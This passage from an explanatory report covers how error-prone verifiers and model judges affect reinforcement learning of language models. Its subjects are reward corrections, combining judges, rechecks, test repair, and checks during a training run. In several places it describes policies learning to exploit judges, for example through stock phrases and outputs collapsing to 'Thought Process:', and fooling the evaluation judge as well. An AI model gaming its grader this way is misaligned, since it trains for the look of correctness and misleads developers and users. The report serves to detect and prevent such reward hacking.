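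Developers can estimate b during training by having a second checker regrade a random sample of rejected responses. Suppose the first checker accepts 600 responses and rejects 400, and a small model regrades 40 of the rejected ones and finds 6 correct. That implies about 60 of the 400 rejected responses were correct, so b is roughly 60 / (600 + 60), or 9%. The estimate assumes that the second checker is right and that the first accepts no wrong responses.

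Cai and colleagues tested both corrections on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using a verifier that accepted 20% of wrong answers. The verifier also rejected 5% of right answers in ordinary formats and 45% in riskier ones, such as decimals. Before training, the model averaged 20.3 on six maths benchmarks. After training, it averaged 31.9 with the forward correction, 31.2 with the backward correction and 17.6 with neither.

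The gains were much smaller with real graders. Cai and colleagues combined a rule checker, a small model that rechecked some of the checker's rejections, and the forward correction. Across four models, the combination raised the average score by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule checker alone.

It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from knowing the error rates. GRPO's usual normalisation would cancel both corrections, so Cai and colleagues replaced it with a fixed scale. Their corrected runs therefore differ from ordinary GRPO in both the rewards and the scaling. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. The forward multipliers are the recorded reward minus a constant, and subtracting a constant doesn't alter the average update. This may explain why the forward correction worked about equally well when Cai and colleagues gave it a wrong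 value of b. A run with uncorrected rewards, the same fixed scale and a well-chosen learning rate would be a fairer comparison.

Neither correction suits errors that depend on the question. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction, even with the true error rates, failed in Zhu and Kang's experiment, which replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong ones. On those questions, the verifier rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one the model tends to give, and a correction based on average error rates can't reverse that. Nobody has tested either correction against errors that the policy can learn to trigger.

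### Combining judges that differ

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judge affects rubric training when everything else stays the same. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with each of five judges, and also with pairs of judges, then tested the resulting models on HealthBench's English prompts. The table leaves out two single judges with middling results.

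| Grader used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 25.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 30.7 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average, disputed responses dropped | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, plain average, disputed responses dropped | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 33.0 |
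| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence, disputed responses dropped | 36.4 |

Changing only the judge moved the score by 4.3 points. A plain average of two judges did worse than the better judge alone. The best method gave more weight to confident ratings and dropped disputed responses.

To weight by confidence, the software reads the probabilities that a judge assigns to each rating from 1 to 5 and uses them to calculate the rating's mean and variance. It then gives the mean a weight of 1 / (1 + variance). Suppose one judge is certain of a 4, while another gives a 50% probability each to 2 and 4. The second judge's mean is 3 and its variance is 1, so its weight is 0.5. The weighted average is (4 + 0.5 × 3) / 1.5 = 3.67, compared with a plain average of 3.5.

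If two ratings of a response on this scale differ by more than 1.2 points, the software replaces that response's reward with the average reward of the undisputed responses in its group. The response's advantage is then zero, so it does not contribute to training.

The 2.5-point lead over the best single judge also appeared when a model from another company graded the answers, though the runner-up changed. The second judge added little cost. Judging fees for a training run were $4.46 with both judges and $18.42 with the larger GPT-4o alone, which trained a worse policy.

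The result is still fragile. In a test of the winning method on half of the prompts, lowering the threshold for a dispute from 1.2 points to 1.0 cut the score from 36.5 to 23.5, below that of the untrained model. Such a small change has no obvious reason to do so much harm, so chance differences between training runs may be large. The confidence intervals for HealthBench don't reflect such differences because they cover only the choice of prompts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Liu and colleagues did train five copies with each method, but the combined judges' lead over the best single judge was only 0.6 points and not statistically significant. The plain average that failed also used a different pair of judges from the winning method, so the experiment doesn't show how a plain average of the winning pair would have done.

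Dropping disputed responses can also discard correct criticism. When Liu and colleagues paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, the disagreements were not random, because GPT-4o-mini was consistently more lenient and gave the higher rating to 99.6% of the dropped responses. One rubric required the reply to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The reply argued the opposite, but GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek rated it 1.96. GPT-4o-mini gave its mistaken rating with near certainty, so weighting ratings by confidence would not have helped. Dropping the reply kept training from rewarding it, but also meant that training could not penalise it.

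Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests, because they often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading judges carried only about as much information as two independent votes. If every pair of judges has the same correlation c between its errors, k judges are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

independent votes. Nine judges are worth two votes when c is about 0.44. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.3. In Kohli's study, cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. A developer with money for another judge should therefore look for one that makes different mistakes.

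### Second opinions, better tests and trusted checks

A common remedy for a checker that wrongly rejects answers is to send its rejections to a second verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV, a small model built for this purpose, raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a similar recheck raised scores by 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%.

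Cai and colleagues had less success. When they used the recheck without the forward correction, three of their four models scored lower than with the rule checker alone. This may be because a second verifier of this kind can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it can add false positives. Suppose a rule checker rejects 14% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, which makes J 0.86. If the second verifier accepts half of those rejected right answers but also 10% of the wrong ones, J falls to 0.83. A policy may also learn to exploit these false positives.

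For programming tasks, the developer can repair the tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests in Zhang's audit removed about half of the undeserved rewards. Another project repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. Its software also ran the repaired tests, which is important because language models often write tests that reject correct programs.

Developers can also train a judge to resist phrases known to fool it. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, this retraining cut average false positives per training run from 655 to 42 and eliminated the eight collapses seen with the original judge. But a new search found phrases that made the retrained judges accept between 8.75% and 31% of wrong responses.

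If developers can't repair the grader, they can instead replace it with a trusted one on some training steps. Egashira and colleagues tried this on their arithmetic problems. When the faulty verifier would have caused a plateau, using a perfect verifier on every tenth step was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. When it would have caused a collapse, the same schedule only slowed the collapse slightly, and preventing it required the perfect verifier on every second step.

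In most cases, the models kept producing whatever fooled the faulty verifier, but combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every response, so the models learned only from the trusted steps. When people supply the trusted verdicts, this remedy therefore requires a lot of grading. Over 500 steps of 256 responses each, they would have to grade 12,800 responses if one step in ten were trusted, and 64,000 if one step in two were.

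### Why accuracy on a fixed test set misleads

Choosing the judge that is most accurate on a set of graded examples can work badly, as the small judges that Xie and colleagues built for rubric training show. Four of them were probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity instead of asking it to write a verdict. The fifth wrote out its verdicts. The table lists each judge's agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers to science questions (1 is perfect) and the rubric score of a policy trained with that type of judge. The untrained policy scored 0.232.

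| Judge | Agreement on fixed answers | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6-billion-parameter probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7-billion-parameter probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4-billion-parameter probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8-billion-parameter probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The most accurate judge trained the worst policy, and the least accurate trained the second best. The two columns aren't perfectly matched, because for training the researchers refitted the probe on a smaller set of answers. They also tested only one kind of policy. They suggest that the larger probes gave many responses nearly the same extreme score, which left GRPO few differences to learn from. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives tiny and possibly meaningless differences as much influence as large ones. For example, four responses that score 0.97, 0.98,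 0.98 and 0.99 get the same advantages as four that score 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8.

A judge that does well on a varied test set may still struggle to rank the similar attempts that GRPO compares. It may also catch fewer wrong answers as the policy improves during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that worked without reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from stronger ones, though that experiment didn't involve reinforcement learning.

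Overall accuracy also counts all errors equally, but an error the policy can learn to trigger does far more harm than a random one. Greater accuracy may improve the policy little even when nothing goes wrong in training. xVerify was far more accurate than the rule-based Math-Verify at classifying answers, but according to Gupta and Joshi it raised the trained policy's score by only 0.8 points.

### A check before and during a training run

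Suppose a developer is about to train a model to answer medical questions, using a model judge that passes or fails each reply. The figures in this example are invented, and another developer could reasonably choose different thresholds.

Before training, the developer collects one reply to each of 400 prompts from the policy it will train. Clinicians find 160 replies right and 240 wrong. The judge accepts 24 of the wrong replies and rejects 32 of the right ones, so a is 10%, b is 20% and J is 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.63 to 0.77.

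The judge then grades every reply twice more. Of the 24 wrong replies it had already accepted, it accepts 20 both times, so averaging would remove few of these errors. The developer reads these 24 replies and finds that 12 open with a long disclaimer. In the whole sample, 32 replies open this way, and 24 of those are wrong. The judge therefore accepts half of the wrong replies that open with a disclaimer but only 6% of the other wrong replies.

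Only 25% of the replies with disclaimers are right, compared with 40% of all replies, so the faulty judge favours a habit that goes with worse answers. Some phrases that also went with worse answers caused a collapse in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. The developer should correct the judge and repeat the test before training starts.

The developer also tests the judge on empty replies, stock openings and correct replies with the key fact removed. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", because the judge accepted such openings as answers.

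During training, the developer collects replies from the current policy to 200 prompts that it has kept out of training. Both the judge and the clinicians grade them. Suppose the developer corrected the judge only partly, and the results are:

| Step | Judge accepts | Clinicians accept | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 43% | 46% | 11% |
| 100 | 49% | 52% | 15% |
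| 150 | 57% | 49% | 35% |
| 200 | 69% | 41% | 62% |

The run should stop at step 150. The clinicians' figure has fallen by only 3 points since step 100, which could easily be chance. But the false positive rate has risen by 20 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points, which is clearer evidence of a problem than the change in accuracy. The developer should return to a copy of the policy from before the rise, find out what the judge has started to reward, and correct the judge. Egashira and colleagues found that longer training can't be relied on to overcome such errors.

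The developer could adopt these rules in advance:

| What to measure | On whose outputs | Result that should stop the run or prevent it from starting |
|---|---|---|
| J | starting policy | lower end of the confidence interval below 0.5 |
| False positive rate with and without a suspicious feature | starting policy | rate at least doubles with the feature, by more than chance would explain |
| Acceptance of empty or altered replies | replies written for the test | any empty reply passes, or more than 5% of those missing the key fact |
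| False positive rate | current policy | rises by 10 points, and by more than the margin of error |
| Judge's pass rate and clinicians' pass rate | current policy | judge's rises at two checks in a row while clinicians' doesn't |
| Share of groups in which every reply gets the same reward | current policy | above 90%, because little is left to learn from |

The limit for J is 0.5 because random errors at that level mean that training needs about four times as much data. The timing of the checks is also a judgement. In the arithmetic experiments, one verifier's false positive rate reached almost 100% by about step 50, so the developer should add checks at around steps 10 and 25.

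A 500-step run with those two checks, plus one every 50 steps, needs 2,800 trusted gradings, including the first 400. At five minutes each, they would take clinicians about 230 hours. A stronger model could do most of the grading, but the policy may learn to fool that model too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies trained with reasoning models as judges also fooled the separate judge meant to measure their real quality. Clinicians should therefore grade part of every sample, and the developer should not use those grades as rewards.
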